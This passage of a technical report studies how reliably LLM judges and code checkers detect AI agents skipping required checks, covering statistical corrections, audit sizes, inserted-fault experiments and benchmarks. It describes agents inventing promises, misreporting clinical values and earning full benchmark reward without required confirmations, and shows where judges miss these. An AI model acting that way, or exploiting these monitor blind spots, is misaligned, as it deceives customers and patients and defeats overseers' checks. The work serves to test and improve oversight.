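When omissions are rare, a one-point error in the assumed specificity can double the estimated omission rate or make it negative, while a 20-point error in the assumed sensitivity barely changes it. This is because the agent performed the check in almost every run, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate applies to nearly all of them. At a 1% omission rate, an error in specificity shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

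Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means that no true rate would produce the observed rate under the assumed error rates. A verifier with a specificity of 0.94 should flag at least 6% of runs, so an observed rate of 5.9% is just below the possible range. Chance can easily produce a gap this small in 10,000 runs, but a large gap means that the assumed error rates are wrong for this ward. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a paper on antibody testing, replaces negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for a single survey, but a ward that averages weekly estimates should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero removes errors only on the low side and so raises the average.

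Edwards and colleagues also give a real example in which the estimate depends on very few cases. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had run the same type of test on 221 people with HIV, of whom 208 tested positive, and on 32 people without it, of whom 1 tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the validation study. If none of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been −1%.

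### Confidence intervals and the choice of calibration cases

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that allows for uncertainty in the alarm rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. They estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a collection of cases with known labels. With A for the alarm rate in n runs, R for the estimated omission rate, and m₁ omitted and m₀ performed checks in the calibration set, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately:

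Variance = [A(1 − A)/n + R² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − R)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

Suppose the ward has verdicts on 10,000 runs and a calibration set of 100 omitted and 100 performed checks. The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, and 99% of the variance comes from the specificity term. A 95% interval would run from 0 to about 6%, so the ward could not tell whether its agent never skips a check or skips one in twenty.

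A different mix of calibration cases narrows the interval at no extra cost. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive for judges with low error rates becomes, in the terms used here:

Performed / omitted calibration cases = (1 − alarm rate) / alarm rate × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate)

For the ward this is about 16 to 1, so 188 of the 200 calibration cases should be performed checks, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. The rule uses the alarm rate in place of the unknown omission rate. With the true rate of 1%, the variance formula gives 99 to 1, but that would lower the standard error only slightly further, to 1.7 points, and leave just two omissions for measuring sensitivity. To estimate the ratio of the two error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot first, for example with ten cases of each label.

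In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 calibration cases, repeated 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies, intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini judged six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, with 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide can separate a strong model from a weak one, but not an omission rate of 1% from one of 5%.

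Since people have to label the calibration cases anyway, they could label a random sample of the agent's runs and count the omissions directly. Lee and colleagues derive when correcting the judge's verdicts gives a smaller variance than direct counting, assuming an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for there to be any omission rate at which correction has the smaller variance. At 0.95, it does so only for omission rates between 6% and 94%. At a 1% omission rate, both must be about 0.99. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for correction to have the smaller variance, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

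### Combining a random sample of labels with the verdicts

A ward can also combine its labels with the verifier's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing so. One of them, prediction-powered inference, measures the verifier's average error on a random labelled sample and subtracts it from the alarm rate in the remaining runs. Suppose people label 1,000 random runs and find 10 omissions, while the verifier raises 59 alarms on the same runs. The alarm rate is then 4.9 percentage points too high. If the alarm rate in the remaining runs is 5.9%, subtracting 4.9 points gives an estimated omission rate of 1%.

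A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labelled runs and uses the verdicts only to adjust for luck in the sample:

Omission rate = omission rate in labelled runs + λ × (alarm rate in unlabelled runs − alarm rate in labelled runs)

The weight λ determines how much the verdicts count, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. When unlabelled runs are plentiful, the best weight is the probability of an omission after an alarm minus the probability after a pass. For the ward's verifier, this difference is only 0.16 because most of its alarms are false. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as maximum likelihood, which chooses the omission rate and the two error rates that make the observed data most probable. They also show that no other estimator in a broad class does better under the same assumptions.

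Their variance formulas give the number of labels each method would need on the ward for a standard error of half a percentage point, assuming unlimited unlabelled runs and a random labelled sample. "Lenient" is the setting used so far, and "strict" is the earlier one with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995.

| Method | 1% omitted, lenient | 1% omitted, strict | 20% omitted, lenient |
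|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 400 | 400 | 6,400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,350 | 410 | 2,350 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,900 | 280 | 1,960 |
| PPI++ | 340 | 200 | 1,720 |

At a 1% omission rate, correcting the lenient verifier with Rogan–Gladen takes about six times as many labels as estimating the rate from labels alone. PPI++ never does worse than labels alone in this calculation, but it saves only 14% of them at the lenient setting. It saves about half at the strict setting, because there are far fewer false alarms to average out. A ward whose verifier produces a score can therefore use a strict threshold to estimate the omission rate, even if it uses a lenient one to alert nurses. These counts are approximate because the formulas assume more omissions than the three or four that a random sample of 340 runs would contain.

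Chen and colleagues checked the theory with simulated sets of 2,000 cases, in which 1% to 10% had labels and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The researchers did not simulate any true rate below 10%, so the results provide little evidence about rare omissions.

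The pattern was similar with real votes from Chatbot Arena. This test compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair and labels for a tenth of them. PPI++ and maximum likelihood gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. Both judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

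The advantage of prediction-powered methods depends on the labelled runs being a random sample of the runs whose omission rate is being estimated. Suppose the ward instead uses its balanced set of 100 omitted and 100 performed checks. The verifier raises 95 correct alarms and 5 false ones. The 5 false alarms offset the 5 omissions it misses, so its average error appears to be zero and prediction-powered inference returns the uncorrected 5.9%. Rogan–Gladen still returns 1%, because it uses the error rates within each class. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation in which true accuracy was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased throughout.

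Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from few labels by constraining maximum likelihood estimation. They use the labelled cases to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, each with a 75% probability of containing the true value. They then find the best-fitting failure rate while keeping the judge's two rates within those ranges. This stops a handful of unusual labels from producing an implausible fit, but it introduces bias if a range excludes the true value. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same model and that the judge's errors are independent across cases.

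Shen and colleagues used Llama models as judges to estimate how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments and, in a second test, how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe replies. Limiting the judge's error rates to ranges calculated from the labels reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to 23% in the first test and by more than 30% in the second when labels were scarce. Their theory covers only error rates fixed at single values, so the support for using ranges comes from the experiments. It also shows that when failures are rare, a wrong assumption about the false-alarm rate causes far more bias than one about sensitivity.

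### Reusing error rates for another agent

The Rogan–Gladen estimator works even when the omission rate in the calibration set differs from the rate being estimated. However, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased accuracy estimates for the given application. A new agent can change the mix of cases, which can alter the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, so measurements made on one agent may not apply to another.

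Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting bias. For omissions, it is:

Bias = [omission rate × difference in sensitivity + (1 − omission rate) × difference in false-alarm rate] / J

The differences are the new agent's values minus the calibration values, and J is calculated from the calibration set. Suppose a second infusion agent also omits 1% of its checks but writes its log differently, so the verifier wrongly flags 7% of its performed checks instead of 5%. Using the first agent's error rates, the ward would estimate that the second agent omits 3.2% of its checks. It would wrongly conclude that the second agent omits checks about three times as often as the first.

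Fiedler shows a larger version of this error with real data. He compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. LLM judges read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. He measured the judges' error rates on a third of the questions and estimated accuracy on the rest.

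On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, and it caught fewer than half of either model's wrong answers. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference.

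To detect such problems, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. He warns that sharing a correction is not proven safe when the interval for the difference contains zero. On his mathematics questions, that interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. In his simulations, the shared correction could be worse than no correction when J was low and differed between models.

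For rare omissions, J is also the wrong quantity to compare. A verifier with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.93 on the second agent has a J of 0.90, exactly as on the first. Fiedler's check would find no difference, but the estimated omission rate would still be 3.2% instead of 1%. A ward should compare the false-alarm rates directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 7%, it would need to label about 2,200 performed checks from each agent. Reusing the error rates therefore saves little labelling unless the same agents remain in service for a long time.

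### Silent verifiers and mismatched counts

If a verifier never raises an alarm, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so J is 0 and the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0/0. An alarm rate of zero is then compatible with any omission rate. For example, if a gate on an ordering agent flags nothing, we can't tell from that alone whether the agent performed every check or the gate cannot detect omissions. Assuming the gate has the ward verifier's error rates would give an omission rate of −5.6%, a clear sign that the assumption is wrong. Testing the gate on known omissions would settle the question.

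The alarm rate and the error rates must also refer to the same unit, either single checks or whole runs. Take runs with 20 due checks, where the agent omits 1% of checks and errors are independent. As calculated earlier, about 70% of these runs raise at least one alarm. Combining that figure with the sensitivity and specificity for single checks gives an estimated omission rate of about 73%, although only 18% of runs contain an omission. Using the whole-run false-alarm rate of 64% and sensitivity of 98% gives the correct 18%, but J falls from 0.90 to 0.34, so the estimate is much less precise than one based on single checks.

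Excused cases can cause the same problem. If physicians cancelled 2% of infusions and the verifier flagged the missing check on each one, the overall alarm rate would rise from 5.9% to 7.8%. The estimated omission rate would then be 3.1% instead of 1% if the verifier's error rates had been measured only on due checks. The ward has to remove cancelled infusions from the alarm count before it applies the correction.

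### Zero errors and the size of audits

A simpler way to look for missed omissions is to audit a random sample of passes. Some may remain even if the audit finds none. If a share p of all passes are really omissions, the chance that n randomly chosen passes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the true share were higher than this bound, a sample with no omissions would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

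| Cases checked without finding an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two, so an audit that finds one missed omission in 300 passes gives a bound of 1.6% rather than 1%. The ward should fix the sample size in advance, because an auditor who keeps sampling until the result looks good will get a bound that is too low.

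A bound of 1% can be weak. The ward's verifier passes 9,410 runs, so a 1% bound allows up to 94 missed omissions. Since the verifier catches 95, a clean audit of 300 passes is compatible with a sensitivity of only about 50%. The verifier actually misses 5 omissions, or 0.05% of passes, and confirming such a low rate with a clean sample would take more than 5,000 passes. A clean audit may not even distinguish a working verifier from one that never raises an alarm. With such a verifier and an agent that omits 0.5% of checks, 300 random passes will all be clean 22% of the time.

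The same bound applies to calibration cases. A verifier that catches all 60 known omissions has a sensitivity of at least about 95% on omissions of that kind, and one that raises no alarm on 300 performed checks has a false-alarm rate of at most about 1%. If that verifier then flags 1% of runs on the ward, every alarm could be false, so the true omission rate could be zero. Setting the specificity to exactly 1 in the variance formula would wrongly remove this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class before calculating the interval.

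These bounds assume that the sampled cases are independent and that the auditor recognises every omission. If the ward takes 300 checks from only 15 runs and errors affect whole runs at once, the sample is effectively 15 cases, and the bound is closer to 20% than to 1%. If the auditor recognises only two-thirds of omissions, finding none in 300 independent passes gives a bound of 1.5%.

Auditing passes and alarms separately gives an estimate that does not depend on error rates measured elsewhere. Suppose the ward examines all 590 alarms and finds 95 real omissions, then audits 300 random passes and finds none. The agent omitted at least 95 checks and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 189, which puts its omission rate between 0.95% and 1.9%. This takes 890 labels, most of them on alarms that nurses would have to investigate anyway.

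## Experiments with deliberately inserted omissions

To measure a verifier's sensitivity, experimenters need cases in which the agent is known to have skipped the required action. If the ward's agent omits 1% of its dose checks, labellers would have to read about 10,000 runs to find 100 omissions. Experimenters can instead create omissions by taking a run in which the agent did everything correctly and deleting or altering one step. They then test whether the verifier flags the altered copy and passes the original. Software engineers have used this technique, called mutation testing, since the 1970s to check whether a program's tests would catch a bug.

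Inserting omissions deliberately makes the labels exact. But the experimenter also chooses the share of faulty runs and the kinds of fault, and both choices affect the published scores.

### A refund desk with one fault per run

Mohammadi's simulated refund desk is such a test. It has seven tools and a written procedure that requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. The agent must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply to the customer. Like many real payment systems, the refund tool enforces almost none of these requirements.

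A fixed script produces the correct runs, which cover six kinds of case, including full-price refunds and orders that belong to another customer. A program then creates each faulty copy by making one edit to a correct run's list of tool calls or to its reply. It replays the edited calls on the simulated desk so that the tool results match them. The final set has 400 runs: 100 correct runs and 50 with each of six faults.

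Five verifiers judged all 400 runs. The first is the checker with eight code rules. The second, the reply-only judge, is Qwen 2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, which receives only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The third, the step judge, is the same model, but it receives the whole run and instructions to check each step against the procedure. The fourth takes the majority of three answers from the step judge. The fifth gives the step judge's task to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of runs each verifier flagged.

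| Inserted fault | Reply changes? | Code rules | Reply-only judge (14B) | Step judge (14B) | Three votes (14B) | Step judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | no | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | no | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Policy request for an invented product | no | 100% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Second order lookup in place of the policy lookup | no | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
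| Run stops before a refund or escalation | yes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Invented promise added to the reply | yes | 0% | 50% | 18% | 16% | 100% |
| None (false alarms on correct runs) | | 0% | 33% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The skipped eligibility check, the missing policy lookup and the early stop all count as omissions here. The step judge flagged 148 of the 150 runs with these omissions and none of the 100 correct runs.

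### Paired discrimination

The reply-only judge had no way to detect a missing eligibility check, because the reply was identical in the faulty run and its original. Its 74% flag rate on refunds made without the check is therefore not evidence that it detected the omission.

The judge's 74% recall for removed eligibility checks only reflects how often it flags correct replies about refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct runs about expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. The program can remove an eligibility check only where a refund is due, so this fault occurred only in cases that the judge already tends to flag. A second lookup of the order can be added to any case, and the judge's recall for that fault was only 34%.

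Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate does not solve the problem. For the skipped check, 74% minus 33% gives a Youden's J of 0.41, although the true value is zero. The overall rate is too low for this comparison because half of the correct runs are of the kinds that the judge never flags. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its own original:

Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their originals flagged

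This is Youden's J calculated on matched cases. On each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge scored 0 and the step judge scored 1. (The 400 runs include the originals of only 251 of the 300 faulty ones, so the score for the skipped check rests on 34 pairs.)

Pairing is still needed when the faults are sorted by their consequences. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing outcome and 45% of the others. After pairing, these figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

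When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later on a newer version of the model-serving software, its recall on the four unchanged-reply faults dropped from 34–76% to 20–26%, but its paired discrimination was still zero. An evaluator who tracked only recall would have concluded that the judge had become much worse at the task, although it could not do the task in either run.

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one, yet its F1 score was 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, neither of which counts the correct runs that a judge passes. Precision was 75% and recall was 99%, because 75% of the runs were faulty and the judge flagged nearly every run. If only 5% of the runs were faulty, a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.10. The 8B judge's paired discrimination was −0.01. Its yes-or-no verdicts gave no information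 about which runs were faulty, but its answers did contain some information, since they named the altered step in 222 of its 297 correct detections.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applies the same design to agents that work in electronic health records. Six open models judged 193 correct runs and 416 faulty copies covering eight types of error. In 38 of the copies, the agent places an order without first retrieving the laboratory result that should justify it, an omission similar to the ward's skipped dose check. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 of these copies.

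When the six judges saw the whole run, they flagged 95% of these copies on average. But their paired discrimination for errors that involve missing steps was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the corresponding originals, compared with only about 6% of correct runs overall. Using the 95% and 6% figures together would therefore greatly overstate the reliability of alarms about skipped laboratory checks.

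### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

Mohammadi's reply-only judge and step judge differ in both their instructions and their input. In a follow-up test, Mohammadi ran the 14B model with each combination of input and instructions, and added the 41 missing original runs so that every faulty run was paired with its original. Mohammadi published the planned comparisons and predictions before running the test.

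| What the judge saw | Instruction | False alarms (141 correct runs) | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

No instruction helped a judge that could not see the agent's steps. When the steps were visible, even the judge told to assess only the reply flagged all 50 refunds issued without an eligibility check, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. Telling the judge to check each step raised that to 50. An operator who relies on a judge to notice every required action should therefore name the actions in the prompt, even if the judge notices the most obvious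 omission without help.

Ghafouri gave the judges evidence in smaller increments. With only the final answer, the judges flagged 56% of correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Adding the agent's tool calls raised paired discrimination on those errors to about 0.5, but the judges still flagged around 40% of correct runs. Adding the record system's responses raised discrimination to 0.81 and reduced false alarms to 7%. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not improve performance overall and made the judges worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a clinical value. On the ward, a verifier would need the dose-limit service's responses as well as the agent's calls to it, but could probably do without the agent's explanations.

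Complete evidence did not help with every fault. Mohammadi's step judge caught 9 of 50 invented promises. Eight of the nine were the same sentence, an apology with a 10-euro voucher, which the judge flagged every time. It caught only one of the 42 runs with the other three sentences. In one run it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. By a keyword count, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of the 41 verdicts where it missed the promise, and in 11 it mentioned the promise and accepted it.

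Voting did not fix this either. In 32 of the voting judge's 42 misses on this fault, none of the three answers had flagged the run, which reflects the correlated errors described earlier. Similarly, Ghafouri found that judges caught only about half of misreported clinical values. In nine of 40 sampled passes, the judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. These results give little reason to trust a judge that mainly checks the steps when the required action is to give someone accurate information.

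### Judging actions before the agent carries them out

A gate on the infusion pump would have to judge the agent's plan before the delivery starts. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested how many planned actions such a judge should review at a time. They took correct plans from two benchmarks, a retail service desk and AppWorld, where agents operate several apps through APIs. In each plan, they replaced one data-changing action with a wrong one that the system would accept. The judges saw the correct and wrong versions separately, in windows of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions, each ending with the action in question.

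None of the inserted errors was an omission. Half were requested actions with a wrong detail, 30% were mostly unrequested actions, and 20% affected something outside the task, such as another customer's order. The study is therefore better evidence about false alarms in pre-execution review than about detection of skipped checks. It is one of the few matched-pair tests with recent commercial models. Each cell gives the share of wrong plans rejected, then the share of correct plans rejected.

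| Judge | Retail, 1 action | Retail, 8 actions | AppWorld, 1 action | AppWorld, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% / 3% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 31% | 98% / 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 53% | 99% / 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95% / 17% | 99% / 100% | 99% / 59% | 99% / 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% / 42% | 97% / 94% | 82% / 32% | 100% / 82% |

For all six judges and in both benchmarks, Youden's J was highest with windows of one or two actions. The eight-action window often gave the best results on wrong plans alone, but in retail the judges using it also rejected nearly every correct plan.

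The main cause in retail was missing evidence. In a long window, the earlier actions have not run yet, so the judge cannot see their results. The prompt included an instruction that a missing result is never evidence of an error, but the judges increasingly cited missing or insufficient evidence when they rejected correct plans. When Han and colleagues gave Llama the results from a replay of the correct plan, its false-alarm rate at eight actions fell from 94% to 29%, and J rose from 0.04 to 0.49. In AppWorld, the same replay removed only about 40% of the increase in false alarms.

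Judges also flagged many correct steps when Xia and colleagues' converter had blanked out the calls, and when Ghafouri showed them calls without responses. An operator who sees a sudden rise in alarms should therefore check what evidence the judge is receiving before concluding that the agent has gotten worse.

### What the scores mean at realistic fault rates

Three-quarters of Mohammadi's runs are faulty, so the judges' precision on them does not apply to a deployment. The paper recalculates precision for a desk where 5% of runs are faulty. The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, which would give it a precision of 100%. But that result is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% (the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval), which would lower its precision to 55%. The reply-only judge's precision would be 9%.

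The table assumes a 1% fault rate and applies Bayes' rule to two of the commercial judges that Han and colleagues tested. Han's rates are for single actions, while Mohammadi's are for whole runs.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real at 5% | Alarms that are real at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge (14B), refund desk | 61% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Step judge (14B), refund desk, observed | 86% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
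| Step judge (14B), refund desk, upper bound | 86% | 3.6% | 55% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, retail, 1 action | 98.5% | 3.2% | 62% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AppWorld, 1 action | 96.8% | 31% | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AppWorld, 1 action | 99.5% | 53% | 9% | 2% |

A more capable judge can make passes far more trustworthy without making alarms more trustworthy. An alarm from GPT-5.6 Sol in AppWorld is as weak as one from the small model that reads only the reply, since both have a positive likelihood ratio of about 1.9. But at a 5% fault rate, a pass from GPT-5.6 Sol lowers the probability of a fault to about 0.06%, while a pass from the small model lowers it only to about 3%.

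The retail figures for Claude Opus 4.8 depend on one false alarm in 31 correct plans. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to about 17%. If the true rate were that high and 5% of actions were faulty, only 24% of its alarms would be real.

Ghafouri reports similar figures for the strongest judge in the health-record study. At a 5% fault rate, 63% of its alarms would be real, and at a 1% fault rate, 25% would be. These figures use the judge's false-alarm rate on all correct runs. For skipped laboratory checks, the six judges raised false alarms on an average of at least 21% of the matching original runs, so at most 19% of alarms would be real at a 5% fault rate.

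Ghafouri also ran the code-based checker on 587 unaltered agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In 9 of them (1.5%), the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result needed for that decision. If this were the true fault rate, about a third of the strongest judge's alarms would be real.

### Why a missing step can be harder to detect than a wrong one

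Paired discrimination was 0.22 higher for wrong values (patients, doses and units) than for missing steps (skipped checks, and orders that the agent reported but never placed). Ghafouri had expected missing steps to be no harder to detect.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) shows the same weakness in plain text. It gives language models an original document and a copy with parts removed, and asks what is missing. The models perform poorly, and do worse when fewer parts are missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders improves their performance substantially, which supports the explanation that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

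Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. In each pair of notes, one was correct and the other either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not help.

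Judges detected omissions better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one, rather than simply looking for anything missing. One version of this method caught 25% of the flawed notes with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 37% with 6.2%.

This may explain why Mohammadi's 14B judge caught every skipped eligibility check. Its prompt gave the required steps in a numbered list, so it could look for each one in a run of only six steps. A judge with a longer rulebook has a harder task. In *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents followed altered guidelines in 318 customer-service conversations, and judges were asked to find the turns that broke the original rules. Depending on the business domain, GPT-5 caught 78% to 84% of these turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 82% to 90%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%.

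In 31 of its 117 misses in the healthcare conversations, GPT-5 overlooked evidence, including clearly missing actions such as a request to upload a document. More often, it matched the turn to the wrong rule, so it never applied the one the agent had broken. A verifier can therefore miss an omission because it has not recognised that the action was required.

### Whether inserted faults resemble real ones

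An inserted fault can leave traces that a real one would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines methods for finding the step at which a run went wrong. A simple classifier based on the words of each turn located 64% of injected failures, while one based on the structure of the run located 45%. The word classifier had no advantage on natural failures, where it located 58% and the structural classifier 63%. The wording of the injected errors had apparently made them easier to locate. The ranking of methods in the study's main test also depended on the mix of injected and natural failures. The most accurate method kept its lead only if more than 63% of the failures were injected, and the test set had 66%.

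Researchers can test for traces left by editing. Ghafouri included 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, and found that these hardly affected the judges. *CatchBench* (2026) checks whether a simple detector of editing artefacts can separate altered runs from clean ones. If it can, the benchmark treats this as label leakage, meaning that the edits themselves reveal which runs contain inserted faults.

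An inserted omission can be incomplete. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 notes, but 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Something similar could happen in an agent's record if the experimenter deletes a dose check but leaves a later message that quotes its result. A judge might then pass the run because of the message, or notice the contradiction and raise an alarm that a real omission would not have triggered.

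Inserted faults can also differ in kind from those that occur naturally. In Han and colleagues' study, 20% of the inserted errors affected another customer, but none of the 113 wrong actions that their own retail agent produced did. Excluding those inserted errors did not change the advantage of short windows. Yang and colleagues kept only violations that a separate LLM judge had missed, so their detection rates are probably too low for ordinary violations. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in data pipelines, the injected faults and ten real incidents had no fault families in common. GPT-5 identified the cause in 43% of the injected cases and 70% of the real ones, but the three models tested ranked the same on both. Inserted faults can therefore make a system look worse than it is, and rankings may carry over to real faults better than the measured rates do.

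The correct runs matter as much as the faulty ones because they determine the false-alarm rate. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 42% of the retail benchmark's reference actions in the one-action window, but only 9% of another model's drafted actions that matched the reference. Scripted runs can also be too easy. Mohammadi tried an extra code rule that required the script's exact order of steps. It raised no false alarms on the 100 scripted runs but flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original eight rules had passed. In many of these runs the agent had merely escalated the case more than once, although in 17 it had also escalated without an eligibility check.

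All of Mohammadi's rates come from one support desk and two small open models, and each faulty run has exactly one fault. To test the judges on an agent's own mistakes, Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 cases. The code rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all early stops. The step-by-step judge caught only 6 of these, though it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops in the same series of tests. In all seven runs it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that read like a resolution, whereas the inserted early stops had all ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed, against 4 for the step-by-step judge. The sample is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge.

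## Failures that agents produce on their own in benchmarks

Inserting faults gives exact labels, but the experimenter chooses the faults. Public benchmarks offer thousands of runs in which agents succeeded or failed without interference. Most of these benchmarks label a run by the state of a database after it ends, which rarely shows whether the agent made a required check before acting.

### What a final database state can prove

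Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind. An agent serves customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The reference solution makes a single change to the database, the return of the bottle. After the run, a program compares the final database with the one that the reference solution produces and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts:

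Reward = database matches (1 or 0) × messages contain the required information (1 or 0)

The method works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, so the researchers reworded the customers' instructions until trial runs showed no ambiguity. The reward is fast to compute and does not depend on what the agent claims. But Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for success, because an agent can process a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires and still receive that reward.

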